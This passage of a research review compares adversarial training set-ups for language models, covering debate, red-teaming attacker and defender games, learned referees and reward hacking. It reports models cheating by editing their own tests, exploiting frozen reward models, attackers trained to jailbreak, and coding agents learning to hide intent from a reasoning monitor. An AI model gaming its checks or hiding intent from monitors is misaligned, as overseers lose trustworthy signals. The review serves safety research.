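| Experiment | Pressure on the proposer | Critic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasky and colleagues | None | Untrained, may agree | More accurate judge in five of eight combinations |
| Arcadia Alignment | Best-of-N, up to 20 | Untrained, may not concede | Less exploitation in programming and Lean |
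| Kenton and colleagues, preliminary | Reinforcement learning | Frozen | No better than a lone proposer |
| Kenton and colleagues, main | Reinforcement learning | Trained, with a word limit | Judge's agreement with the truth holds |

The most important difference is probably how much the proposer trains against the critic. A fixed critic can make a judge more accurate on ordinary solutions and still fail against a proposer that has had thousands of chances to learn how the critic responds. All the results in the table are compatible with this explanation.

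The task may matter too. A critic can prove a program wrong with a single failing input. The Gemini judge had to judge the final answer, which can be right even if a step in the solution is wrong. As Kenton and colleagues point out, the judge may then have to work out the answer independently, which is much harder than confirming a flaw. A fixed critic that can find flaws but not solve the problem would be less useful for that task.

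Arcadia Alignment turned off private reasoning for its debaters to save money, but this can't explain why it got the better result. Without private reasoning, the critic often listed several supposed flaws and retracted them before finding a real one. By then the judge had reason to distrust it, which would make the fixed critic look worse than it is. Letting the judge reason in the programming debates changed little, except that a lone proposer became more accurate.

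### Earlier evidence that an opponent helps

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael had already found that training debaters to win raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points. Two copies of a small Llama model argued for different answers to questions about a story, and the judge, a fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo, could see only the parts of the story they quoted. Training a model to persuade the judge with no opponent made it more persuasive but didn't make the judge more accurate.

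By the end of training, the debaters quoted nearly twice as many words from the story as at the start, while the models trained alone quoted 70% fewer and mostly repeated themselves. The debaters' success also carried over much better to a different judge, which suggests that they relied less on one judge's quirks.

The debaters' replies to each other seem to have contributed little. The judge was right 77% of the time in debates and 75% of the time when it read two arguments by models that had trained without an opponent and hadn't seen each other's work. An opposing argument may keep a player honest just by giving the judge something to compare. However, both debaters kept learning, so the experiment doesn't show whether a frozen opponent would have had the same effect.

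### Fixed opponents in red-teaming

In red-teaming, researchers have compared fixed and learning opponents more directly. Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, trained a Qwen2.5 7B defender against an attacker that also learned, and another against a frozen copy of the attacker:

| | Frozen attacker | Learning attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, WildJailbreak | 12.7% | 19.8% |
| Harmless prompts answered, WildJailbreak | 91.6% | 96.8% |
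| Harmless prompts answered, XSTest | 81.2% | 94.5% |
| Win rate for general helpfulness, AlpacaEval 2 | 23.5% | 33.2% |

The defender trained against a frozen attacker was safer by the measure in the first row, but it refused more harmless requests and gave less helpful answers. It had moved towards the defender's usual shortcut of refusing anything that looks suspicious. The attacker in this game also earns reward when the defender refuses a harmless request, so an attacker that keeps learning may keep finding new ways to make harmless requests look suspicious, and a defender that refuses them loses reward.

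Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TriPlay-RL*, looked at the attacker instead. In their full method, attacker, defender and evaluator take turns to learn. They compared this with an attacker trained on its own, and tested both with and without a penalty for repetitive attacks. Their diversity score is higher when attacks are less alike:

| Attacker's training | Diversity | Success against a weak model | Success against Llama 3.1 8B |
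|---|---|---|---|
| Learning opponents, penalty | 0.588 | 85.4% | 6.6% |
| Learning opponents, no penalty | 0.514 | 90.9% | 6.0% |
| Alone, penalty | 0.156 | 95.1% | 2.8% |
| Alone, no penalty | 0.004 | 98.2% | 0.2% |

Training the opponents increased diversity more than the penalty did. When the attacker was trained alone without a penalty, it wrote almost the same prompt every time, and that prompt nearly always worked on the weak model but almost never on Llama. This is good evidence that a fixed opponent encourages a player to rely on one weakness. But the full method also trained the evaluator, so the increase in diversity may not be due entirely to training the defender.

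The case for a learning opponent is fairly strong in red-teaming, but in debate it rests mostly on one preliminary trial and on what one would expect from long training.

### Two roles in one network

When two roles share a network, every update for one also changes the other. La Malfa and colleagues argue that this weakens the attacker in Self-RedTeam, where one model plays both sides.

Let r be the defender's reward, so that the attacker gets −r, and let ∇ log π(text) be the change in the weights that makes a text more likely. Averaged over many games, the combined update for the shared network is

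r × [∇ log π(answer | prompt) − ∇ log π(prompt)]

When the defender resists an attack, r is positive, so the first term makes the safe answer more likely and the second makes the model less likely to write that attack again. When the attack succeeds, r is negative, so the update makes the harmful answer less likely and the attack more likely.

A separate attacker would also drop attacks that fail, so this is not a fault in itself. The trouble comes from applying both changes to the same weights. Write g_D for the direction that improves the defender and g_A for the one that improves the attacker. After a small step of size η along g_D, the attacker's expected reward changes by about

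η × (g_A · g_D)

The dot product is negative when the two directions conflict. For example, if a network has only two weights, with g_D = (1, 0) and g_A = (−0.8, 0.6), the dot product is −0.8, so a defender step of 0.01 lowers the attacker's reward by about 0.008. If the network takes both steps together, it moves along (0.2, 0.6), and the attacker's step cancels 80% of the defender's improvement. With separate weights, each player would move the full distance in its own direction. The attacker would still get less reward against a better defender, but the defender's updates would not weaken its ability to write attacks.

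La Malfa and colleagues think that such a model can end up agreeing with itself, which they call self-consistency. It stops writing attacks that seriously test its own defences, and the rewards stabilise even though attacks written by others would still work. In that case the defender wins because its opponent is weak, without exploiting the referee.

Their derivation treats attacker and defender as the same distribution over text and leaves out the instructions that assign the model its role. This omission matters because those instructions allow one network to write attacks in one role and refuse them in the other. If the network separates the roles well, g_A and g_D will be nearly at right angles, and a step for one will hardly affect the other. The derivation shows how interference could happen, but experiments are needed to measure how much occurs.

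### Separate adapters on a frozen base

Their remedy freezes one copy of the original model and trains a small adapter for each role, so the attacker's updates can't change the defender's adapter, or the reverse. This kind of adapter, called a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), adds the product of two thin matrices to a large matrix of weights. For a matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, full training adjusts 16 million numbers. A rank-16 adapter adjusts only 128,000, in one matrix of 4,000 × 16 and another of 16 × 4,000. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the larger adapters added about 250 million parameters, or 1.8%, and training took five hours on three GPUs.

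La Malfa and colleagues then made the two methods play each other on 100 harmful requests, with GPT-5.4 deciding which attacks had succeeded:

| Attacker and target | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter attacker against shared-weight defender | 17% | 18% |
| Shared-weight attacker against adapter defender | 6% | 6% |
| Adapter attacker against the original model | 35% | 24% |
| Shared-weight attacker against the original model | 18% | 9% |

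The last two rows are the better evidence about attackers because both use the same target. For the smallest model, part of the difference has little to do with adversarial skill, since the shared-weight attacker often gave advice on improving the prompt instead of writing an attack, according to GPT-5.4's review of the transcripts. The 7B attacker did write proper attacks, but they were poorly disguised and short, averaging about 90 tokens compared with 251 for the adapter version.

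The finished defenders are weaker evidence for separation. Adapters beat shared weights on all seven tests of resistance to harmful requests with the 3B model, but shared weights were ahead on five of the seven with the 14B model. One 7B run with adapters was fine at step 50 but had collapsed by step 100, when attacks succeeded every time on two of the tests and the model complied with only 3% of the harmless XSTest requests. A typical output from runs that collapsed like this was a string of exclamation marks.

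The comparison is also confounded, because training updated all of the shared-weight model's parameters but only one or two percent of the adapter model's per role. Freezing the base model protects its existing abilities, which probably explains why the 3B adapter model kept its scores on reasoning tests while the shared-weight one lost about seven percentage points. Any of the other gains could also come from freezing rather than from separating the roles.

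### Full separation

MAGIC trains two complete models in turn, freezing one while the other learns. On WildJailbreak, attacks on its 7B Qwen defender succeeded 20% of the time, compared with 44% for Self-RedTeam. With the 14B model, the rates were 8% and 40%. However, the 14B MAGIC defender answered only 94% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, compared with 99% for Self-RedTeam, and its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 31%, compared with 42%.

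Separate training is only one of several differences between MAGIC and Self-RedTeam. MAGIC's attacker first learned 20 ways of disguising a request from worked examples, and its defender trained with the same classifier, Qwen3Guard, that graded the results. Self-RedTeam's defender trained with a different one. When Wen and colleagues used an attacker without this preparation, attacks on the final defender succeeded only 8% of the time, but the defender answered 88% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts instead of 97%. The attacker's starting skill evidently affects the balance between safety and refusal, whatever weights it uses.

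TriPlay-RL uses a separate model for each of its three roles. Its 14B defender cut successful attacks on one safety benchmark from 31.5% to 4.6%, with hardly any change in general reasoning. Tan and colleagues leave open whether a single model could play all the roles. They expect a conflict, because training a model to attack is likely to make it less safe, and training it to defend may make it a worse attacker.

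### The case for sharing

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their proposer and critic may interfere with each other because they share a network, but separate full models would have doubled the memory needed for the weights. Their debates still worked, and so did hide-and-seek, where all the agents shared their parameters. These results show that a shared network can produce strong opponents.

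Interference may depend on how much the two jobs have in common. A proposer and a critic both need to understand the mathematics, so an update that helps one will often help the other. Hiders and seekers both need to move around and handle boxes. An attacker and a defender in red-teaming also share some knowledge, but the attacker has to write what the defender has to refuse. Tan and colleagues draw a similar contrast between mathematics and safety. If they are right, La Malfa and colleagues' argument applies mainly to red-teaming.

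### An experiment that would separate the effects

A cleaner test would start from one base model, one frozen judge and one set of debate rules, and train the proposer under four conditions:

| Condition | Critic | Adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Lone proposer | None | One, for the proposer |
| Frozen critic | Untrained | One, for the proposer |
| Shared training | Trained | One, for both roles |
| Separate training | Trained | One for each role |

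The shared adapter should have rank 32 and the separate ones rank 16, so that both conditions train the same number of parameters. Every proposer should get the same learning rate and number of updates on its own solutions, which would also remove the slower training in the original Gemini comparison.

Comparing the judge's two error rates with a trained critic and with a frozen one would show what the critic's training does. If training the critic keeps the proposer from exploiting the judge, the judge should accept fewer wrong solutions than it does with a frozen critic, and the difference should grow as training continues. If the critic learns to exploit the judge, the judge should reject more correct solutions, and both effects could occur in the same run.

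To test for interference, researchers could give every trained critic the same set of solutions with known answers, and measure the dot product of the two roles' updates during shared training. If La Malfa and colleagues are right, the product should be negative and shared training should produce a weaker critic. The same comparison would take little extra work in red-teaming, where their experiments lack only a single adapter trained in both roles. If that adapter produced attackers as strong as their separate ones, the improvement would come from freezing the base model, and developers could keep both roles in one adapter.

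## Should the referee learn during the game?

A trained opponent can point out a referee's errors but doesn't correct them. In a GAN, the discriminator corrects its own errors because it keeps training on the generator's latest images. Most judges and classifiers in debate and red-teaming stay frozen, but developers could retrain them too.

Frozen referees have practical advantages. A developer can measure their error rates in advance, a reward of 0.8 means the same late in training as early on, and other researchers can repeat the run. But the player can keep testing a frozen referee until it finds an error, and then be rewarded for exploiting that error every time. In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen model on mathematics with a frozen reward model that graded about 89% of answers correctly on a benchmark and was given the reference answer. After about 120 steps,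 the rewards jumped to nearly 1 and accuracy collapsed. The model's average score on five mathematics tests fell from 54.9% before training to 38.9% at the end.

Correcting the errors once and freezing the referee again may not be enough. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a model to act as a clinical counselor, using a reward model fitted to psychologists' preferences. They collected the habits the counselor had used to exploit the reward model, added about 15,000 examples of them to the reward model's training data, and started again. The counselor exploited the new reward model too, mostly through different habits.

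A learning referee can close these gaps as they appear, but it can also overpower the player, as a discriminator does when the generator's gradient vanishes. It can drift from the truth if its training labels are wrong. Progress also becomes harder to measure, because a rising reward may mean that the player has improved or that the referee has become more lenient.

### An accompanist that repeats itself

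*Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (Wu, Brade and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to accompany a live melody with chords. It picks a chord for each sixteenth note before hearing the matching melody note. A model that only imitates written songs does this badly, because the songs contain hardly any mistakes to recover from. Reinforcement learning lets the model practise recovering from its own mistakes. The main reward, for coherence, comes from frozen models that distinguish matching melodies and chords from mismatched ones.

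The model learned to repeat a few simple chords that suit almost any melody. One musician said of an earlier system trained this way that "it just keeps giving me the same two chords". A penalty for playing the same chord more than four times in a row didn't solve the problem, perhaps because a model can avoid the penalty by alternating between chords. As in mode collapse, each chord is acceptable by itself, and the problem is repetition.

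Generative adversarial post-training, or GAPT, adds a discriminator that learns to tell the model's chord sequences from those in real songs. The reward becomes

R = R_coh + R_rules + R_adv, with R_adv = −log(1 − D(y))

Here R_coh is the coherence reward, R_rules collects the penalties for repetition, long silences and invalid output, and D(y) is the discriminator's estimated probability that the chord sequence y came from a real song. The adversarial reward is 0.11 when D = 0.1, 0.69 when D = 0.5 and 2.30 when D = 0.9. The discriminator doesn't receive the melody, so lifelike chords that don't fit it score well on realism but badly on coherence. Safe, repetitive chords do the reverse.

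### One cycle of the gate

Wu and colleagues limit how often they update the discriminator so that it doesn't overpower the model. For the first 200 policy updates, they update it once after every five policy updates. After that, they update it only when the average adversarial reward over the last three policy updates exceeds 1.0. If every sequence had the same score, this threshold would correspond to D ≈ 0.63, which means the discriminator scores the model's chords as somewhat more likely to be real than fake.

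An invented cycle shows how the gate works. Suppose the previous two adversarial rewards were 0.6 and 0.7.

| Policy update | Adversarial reward | Average of last three | Discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 301 | 0.8 | 0.70 | Frozen |
| 302 | 1.0 | 0.83 | Frozen |
| 303 | 1.1 | 0.97 | Frozen |
| 304 | 1.2 | 1.10 | Updated |
| 305 | 0.6 | 0.97 | Frozen |
| 306 | 0.7 | 0.83 | Frozen |

For the first three updates, the model gets better at meeting a fixed target. After update 304, the discriminator trains on the model's current chords and on real ones, and learns a new difference between them. Similar chords now earn only 0.6, and the discriminator stays frozen while the model catches up.

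In the actual run, the discriminator was updated 40 times in the first phase and 27 times during the remaining 800 policy updates. At the original rate, it would have been updated 160 times over those 800.

### What the musicians noticed

Wu and colleagues measured harmony as the share of time that the melody note belongs to the chord, and diversity as roughly the number of distinct patterns across all the accompaniments. On melodies held out of training, the results were:

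| Accompaniment | Harmony | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.368 | 29.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, no discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 |
| Reinforcement learning with discriminator | 0.497 | 26.6 |
| The original songs | 0.727 | 27.9 |

The discriminator restored most of the lost variety. Across three runs, diversity rose by several times the variation between runs, but harmony rose by only about as much as it varied between runs, so it may not have improved.

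Twelve experienced musicians then played with the imitation model, the earlier system that repeats itself, and GAPT, without knowing which was which. They played a set melody, changed key halfway through an improvisation, and improvised with the model. GAPT had the highest average rating on all three questions. Its lead over the earlier system was statistically significant for how quickly it adapted and how much control the musicians felt they had, but Wu and colleagues don't report a significant lead for how well the harmony matched. The comparison doesn't isolate the discriminator's effect, because the earlier system also trained on one collection of songs instead of three and lacked a term that encourages variety. The musicians didn't play with the closest control, which is GAPT without its discriminator.

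When Wu and colleagues doubled the discriminator's weight, harmony fell to 0.456 and diversity didn't rise. When they removed the rule penalties, the model exploited the remaining rewards with malformed chord sequences. This is surprising, because a discriminator trained on real songs should easily recognise such sequences. One possible reason is that R_adv can't fall below zero, so a model can give it up entirely if it gains more from coherence. The gate then keeps the discriminator frozen.

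### Where the fresh truth comes from

A learning referee needs new labels, and other designs get them from sources that track the truth more or less directly. Hong and colleagues use a program called Math-Verify, which extracts the final answer from a solution and compares it with the answer key. In their test, 96% of the answers it accepted were right, but it accepted only 63% of the right answers because it couldn't parse the others. They therefore use a solution the program accepts as the good example. A language model rewrites it to reach a wrong answer, and the reward model learns to score the original higher. The program must also reject the rewritten version, but this check is weaker, because 204 of the 738 answers it rejected in the test were correct.

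With these updates, which Hong and colleagues call Cooper, the Qwen model reached 58.0% instead of collapsing to 38.9% as it did with the frozen reward model. But using the program alone as the reward gave 57.5%. A small Llama model showed the same pattern, with 42.7% for Cooper, 24.8% for the frozen reward model and 42.2% for the program. So most of the benefit was available without a learned referee. The reward model's accuracy on the benchmark stayed close to 89.7% throughout. This is reassuring about drift but is weak evidence about exploitation, because the frozen version began with almost the same accuracy and still failed.

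A learned referee helps more when the checker misses something. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) multiply a checker's 0-or-1 score by a discriminator's estimate of how likely the output is to have come from a set of demonstrations. Their clearest test is an arithmetic task in which the model submits its solution and the file that tests it, so it can cheat by editing the tests. With the checker alone, the model cheated more than 96% of the time, even with a penalty for moving away from its starting point. With the discriminator added, it cheated 1% of the time, and true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%. Cheating spread around step 30, then fell as the discriminator apparently learned to recognise it.

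Multiplying the two parts of the reward discourages cheating more than adding them would. Suppose the discriminator gives a cheat 0.05 and an honest, correct solution 0.95. With multiplication, the cheat gets about 5% as much reward as the honest solution. With addition, the rewards would be 1.05 and 1.95, so the cheat would still get more than half as much. Damani and colleagues tried adding them and got much worse results on this task. The music model's reward is also a sum, which may be why the model could look unreal and still get enough reward when it had no rule penalties.

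To keep the discriminator from forgetting old tricks, Damani and colleagues use two **replay buffers**, which store past outputs. One holds the most recent outputs that passed the checker, and the other holds a random sample of all outputs that have passed so far. Each buffer supplies half of the model outputs in every training batch. They also update the discriminator only when its accuracy on the latest outputs falls below 80%. This gate serves the same purpose as the one in GAPT but depends on the referee's accuracy instead of the player's reward.

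The demonstrations for the arithmetic task came from OpenAI's o4-mini, and 10% of them were cheats. If the model cheated 96% of the time, an ideal discriminator would give a cheat a score of 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.96), or about 0.09. If the model cheated only 10% of the time, cheats and honest solutions would both score 0.5, and the discriminator would no longer discourage cheating. The measured cheating rate of 1% is lower than this theory predicts. The second buffer may help explain the difference, because it still contains cheats from the earlier outbreak, which the discriminator still treats as fakes.

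A referee can also learn the wrong thing from real examples. Damani and colleagues trained another model to write stories, using 25,000 human stories as demonstrations. A discriminator that read the full text relied heavily on length, so the length of the model's stories swung up and down. They had to give the discriminator short descriptions of plot, style and tone instead. The model's win rate against human stories then rose from 2% to 22%, with GPT-5.5 as judge.

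*CORE* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) guards against a similar mistake in video. A referee trained only to tell real videos from generated ones would reward videos for looking real, even if they weren't good. The referee in *CORE* therefore also learns to rank preferred real videos above less preferred ones. It is updated ten times on the generator's current samples for every generator update. With a frozen reward model, the reward rose from 0.64 to 0.74 over 1,000 updates, while a score for the amount of motion fell from 68 to 28. With the full method, CoRe, the motion score rose to 87, and the total score on VBench, a standard video test, rose from 83.96 to 84.92. Image quality fell from 67.9 to 64.4, and the appearance of subjects was slightly less consistent.

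Baldo and colleagues use the least direct source, another model's opinion. In their method, Dynalize, the reward model stays frozen. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses with their scores and may write one new penalty for a bad habit that the reward model seems to favor. A smaller model checks every response against the current penalties, and each match subtracts 0.5 from the reward. Dynalize removes penalties that no response triggers any more.

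Without penalties, about 60% of the counselor's replies eventually began with "Okay", and in a second experiment nearly every short story contained the word "galactic". Late in training, the counselor averaged 3.84 on a six-point scale with Dynalize and 3.39 without it. Creative writing scored 60.8 out of 100 with Dynalize and 56.0 without it. Both Dynalize scores were also higher than those of the best checkpoints from ordinary training, so stopping ordinary training early would not have worked as well.

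Penalties work only after a habit has become common enough to notice, and they may teach players to hide it. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues describe coding agents trained with a monitor that read their written reasoning. Once the monitor affected the reward, the agents could learn to hide their intent and keep cheating.

### Does a learning referee need an outside anchor?

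All these designs give the referee something from outside the game, such as real songs, a checker or human preferences. The usual argument is that a learning referee needs such an **anchor**, because otherwise the player and the referee can settle on the same error. Wang and colleagues make this argument in their survey, citing URPO, a method in which a model's own judgments often failed to produce a reliable referee without human preference data.

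Suppose a referee accepts a certain wrong argument 60% of the time, and its developer retrains it on labels set by majority vote among its own verdicts. Every new label would then mark the argument as correct, and the referee would learn to always accept it. If an answer key supplied 20% of the labels, the referee would still end up accepting the argument 80% of the time. But if each of the other labels came from a single verdict instead of a majority, the same 20% would be enough to bring acceptance down from 60% to 48%, then 38%, and eventually almost to zero over repeated rounds of retraining. The share of labels that must come from an answer key therefore depends on how the developer turns the referee's verdicts into labels.

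Zhou's self-grading experiment comes closest to a real test. Its pass rate rose without any gain in accuracy, which fits the argument, but the new wrong answers also fooled the original model, so a frozen referee would probably have failed about as badly. The experiment suggests that learning without an anchor doesn't help the referee, but doesn't show that such learning makes the referee worse.

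Anchoring the referee to real videos also isn't sufficient. Su and colleagues report runs in which the motion score rose to between 84 and 90, then fell below 20 as the generator began producing nearly static videos. They call these runs "unanchored", but the referee was still learning from real videos. The runs differed from CoRe in the generator's objective, which was to reach a fixed score of 0.9. The reward model gave both real and generated videos only about 0.55, so every update pushed the generator to score higher. In CoRe, a generated video only has to match the score of a real video for the same prompt, and on 44% of updates it already did. Another term keeps the generated videos' features close to those of the real ones. These results suggest that the player needs a reasonable stopping point as well as a well-informed referee.

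| Design | Outside anchor | What still went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GAPT | Real songs | Malformed chords when the rule penalties were removed |
| Cooper | Answer checker | No collapse, but little gain over the checker alone |
| Checker times discriminator | Checker and demonstrations | Swings in story length when the discriminator read full text |
| CoRe | Real videos, ranked by preference | Nearly static videos when the target score was fixed |
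| Dynalize | Frozen model of human preferences | Common habits became rarer but didn't disappear |

Dynalize is the hardest case for the anchor argument because performance improved even though nobody checks whether its penalties are right. Its reward model still carries the psychologists' judgments, but those were the same in the run that declined, so the improvement came from the new model's judgments. The evidence of improvement also comes from language models. The model that wrote the penalties also scored the counseling conversations, and although two other models found gains at least as large, all three could share the same biases. If psychologists also preferred the Dynalize counselor, the condition would have to be looser, because a capable model that isn't being trained in the game might be enough of an anchor.

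In the Gemini debates with a word limit, the judge's agreement with the truth held up even though the critic was learning and the training used no correct answers. If the judge and critic count as one referee, its only anchor is the judge's ability to check the critic's claims. This suggests that an anchor must be outside the players' control and right more often than wrong on the points they dispute, but doesn't have to supply the answer to every problem.

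Cooper is well suited to testing the condition directly, but Hong and colleagues don't report either of two useful controls. The first would replace the checker's labels with the reward model's own verdicts and track how often the reward model accepts wrong answers. If that rate stayed as low as it does with the checker over equally long training, the checker's labels would be unnecessary. The second would keep the checker but retrain the reward model only on solutions collected before training began. If this also prevented the collapse, the benefit would come from the extra training data or from the reward model changing while the player trains, and labels on new solutions would matter less than these designs imply.

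### Compared with a frozen judge and a critic

No experiment has compared a learning referee with a frozen judge and a trained critic on the same task, so we can compare their computing demands only roughly. In the Gemini debates, the critic took up about half of each training batch and required a lower learning rate. GAPT's discriminator needed only 67 updates in a run of 1,000. CoRe trains only a small part of its reward model, and a full run took about two hours on four high-end GPUs. Damani and colleagues use a discriminator as large as the model it grades, and Dynalize runs a 35-billion-parameter judge on every response.

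New ground-truth labels can cost more than computing. Damani and colleagues used 22,000 human bug fixes for one task, while a critic needs no demonstrations or answer key. This advantage matters most when the player becomes better than the people or programs that could supply the labels. A discriminator may even hold back a player that surpasses its examples, because it can easily distinguish unusually good work from ordinary human work. A critic can still be useful then if it can point to a flaw the judge can check.

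The two methods also tend to fail in different ways. A trained critic can make the judge reject correct solutions, as it did when Kenton and colleagues removed the word limit. A learning referee has no opponent that gains from false rejections, but it can learn to reward a superficial feature such as length, or be slow to catch a new trick the player has found. A developer can detect the critic's exploitation by tracking the frozen judge's two error rates. With a learning referee, those rates can change because either the player or the referee has changed. To tell which, the developer would have to save earlier referees and have old and new versions grade the player's latest work, with people or a checker supplying the correct verdicts.

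## Can the rules of debate remove the advantage?

Retraining the judge requires correct labels, which are scarce when the work is too hard to check. Debate theorists instead leave the judge alone and look for rules under which neither player gains by misleading it. They have proved several theorems about such rules, mostly describing how a debate ends when the players choose the best strategies open to them, but these theorems don't establish whether training produces such players.

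### What a judge with little time can settle

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. One of its examples is counting prime numbers.

Suppose the question is how many primes there are below 100. The answer is 25, but the proposer says 26. The rules require it to say how many lie in each half of the range, and the two figures must add up to 26, so at least one of them is wrong. The critic points to a half with a wrong figure, the proposer splits that half, and so on:

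| Range in dispute | Primes claimed | Actual primes |
|---|---|---|
| 0–99 | 26 | 25 |
| 50–99 | 11 | 10 |
| 75–99 | 5 | 4 |
| 88–99 | 3 | 2 |
| 88–93 | 2 | 1 |
| 91–93 | 1 | 0 |
| 91 | 1 | 0 |

The judge only has to check six sums and then whether 91 is prime. It isn't (7 × 13 = 91), so the proposer loses. A range of a billion numbers would take about 30 splits. A truthful proposer can't lose this game, because the critic has no false figure to point to.

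The general theorem concerns a judge that works in polynomial time, meaning its working time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Such a judge can settle the problems in the class P by itself. If one player shows it a solution to check, it can settle those in NP. With two perfect debaters and a polynomial number of turns, it can settle everything in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on the number of moves.

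The judge doesn't have to read much. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), one debater writes out every step of a computation and the other points to a single faulty step. The judge reads the pointer, the step's result and its two inputs, which total 23 bits for a computation of about a million steps.

These theorems assume debaters with unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues call their complexity results "analogies only". They also ran a small experiment with an imperfect judge, an image classifier that had to identify a handwritten digit from four pixels. An honest player and a liar took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. When the liar did not have to name its false digit in advance, the honest player won 51% of games if it moved first and 68% if it moved second. When the liar did have to name it, the honest player won 84%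 moving first and 87% moving second. Requiring the liar to commit therefore removed most of the advantage of moving second. However, these players chose their moves by search and were not trained.

### A false claim that nobody can locate

The critic in the prime-counting game always knew which half was wrong, but a real critic often won't. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics problems. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, although neither could say where. Barnes and Christiano call these **obfuscated arguments**.

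Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a very large number from cryptography. A quick test shows that it isn't prime without revealing its factors, which are far harder to find. A dishonest proposer says that the number is prime because it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. At least one of those claims is false, but a critic that could reliably identify the false one each time the range was split could factor the number.

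The same trick works for any false claim F. The proposer picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false and that nobody present can settle. It then argues that A is true and that A implies F. The argument fails at A if A is false, and at the implication if A is true. The proposer can defend each part in the same way, so after ten rounds there are 1,024 small claims, exactly one of which is false. A judge who checks one claim at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding the false one.

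Distrusting every long argument isn't a solution, because a true argument can also be long and depend on every step. A dishonest critic can then say that there must be a mistake somewhere, and the judge sees much the same debate as before. If the judge sides with the proposer unless the critic locates an error, obfuscated arguments get through. If it accepts the critic's general doubts, it rejects sound arguments. (Barnes and Christiano don't think the RSA example itself would fool a judge, since the honest side could explain that factoring is hard. They found the physics arguments much harder to tell from honest ones.)

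### Why theorists worried about the proposer and experiments caught the critic

Obfuscation is mainly a worry about the player who speaks first, but in the 2026 training runs the critic spoke last and learned to win against correct solutions. These findings are compatible because the players exploit different weaknesses.

In the theorems, the judge is always right about the smallest claims, and the truth of every larger claim follows from those verdicts. A player can exploit the judge's lack of time but not its errors. The theorems therefore don't cover the kind of exploitation possible in the training runs, where the judges read the whole exchange and made errors that a player could provoke, for example with the long critiques that Kenton and colleagues had to cap.

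The critic's burden of proof also differed. In the prime-counting game, the critic has to choose one claim, which the judge eventually checks, but the critics in the training runs could attack a solution in general terms. When the Qwen critic called every proof incomplete, this was an example of Barnes and Christiano's reverse case, in which a critic casts doubt on a true argument without locating a flaw.

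Obfuscation is probably also harder to learn than bluster. The proposer needs a long argument with an error that a critic of equal ability can't find, and math competition problems rarely allow one. So the lack of obfuscation in these runs is weak evidence that the theorists were wrong to worry. Requiring the critic to name one step for the judge to check would probably make bluster less effective, but on harder problems it could make obfuscation more effective.

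### Prover-estimator debate, round by round

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) replaces the proposer with a prover and the critic with an estimator. The estimator only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true and doesn't need to locate a flaw. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras published the protocol in 2025, and the July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem.

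The rewards depend on the number of splits, d, and a number ρ (rho), which measures how easily errors in the subclaims can overturn a conclusion. The game proceeds as follows:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives the probability that the answer is yes. A random draw with that probability produces a yes or a no. If the draw matches the prover's answer, the prover earns 1/ρ^(d+1).
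2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right. It then splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a joint probability for the subclaims, so it can say, for instance, that exactly one of them is false.
4. A random draw from those probabilities gives each subclaim an answer. Together, the answers imply that the claim is true (1) or false (0). If the prover said "too low", it earns this result minus the estimator's earlier probability, multiplied by 1/ρ^k, where k counts the splits left, including this one. If it said "too high", the sign is reversed, and if it said "about right", it earns nothing.
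5. The prover chooses which subclaim to debate next.
6. After the last split, the judge rules on the chosen subclaim. The prover is paid by the same formula, with the judge's verdict as the result and a multiplier of 1.

The estimator's reward is always the negative of the prover's. The stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round, so an estimator that starts with a false probability loses more when it is caught later than it saved at the start.

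For a small example, take the claim that at least two of three trials found that a drug works. All three did, and the prover says yes. There is one split, into the three trials, and ρ is 2, so the multipliers are ¼, ½ and 1. The prover always says "too low" and picks one trial for the judge to check. Its average rewards are:

| Estimator's probabilities | Opening | After the split | After the verdict | Total |
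|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% for the claim, then 100% for each trial | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 20% for the claim, then 100% for each trial | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 20% for the claim, then 20% that all three succeeded and 80% that none did | 0.05 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

In the second row, the estimator contradicts itself and the prover earns ½ × (1 − 0.2). In the third row, the estimator is consistent but the judge contradicts it. The estimator loses least by being honest from the start.

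Now suppose the prover makes a false claim that depends on ten parts, one of which is false, and neither player knows which. The estimator can give the claim a 0% chance of being true and each part a 90% chance, since exactly one part is false and each is equally likely to be the false one. These estimates are consistent, so the prover earns nothing on average after the split. If it picks a part and says "too low", nine times in ten the judge confirms the part and the prover earns 0.1, but one time in ten it loses 0.9. Obfuscation therefore gives the prover no advantage, even though neither player knows where the flaw is.

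### What the stability condition excludes

The estimator could give the same reply to a true claim. Suppose all ten parts are true, but the estimator gives the claim 0% and says one part is false. The prover earns nothing until the judge's verdict, when it earns 0.1. An honest estimator would have lost 0.25 at the start, so with ρ set to 2, the estimator does better by lying.

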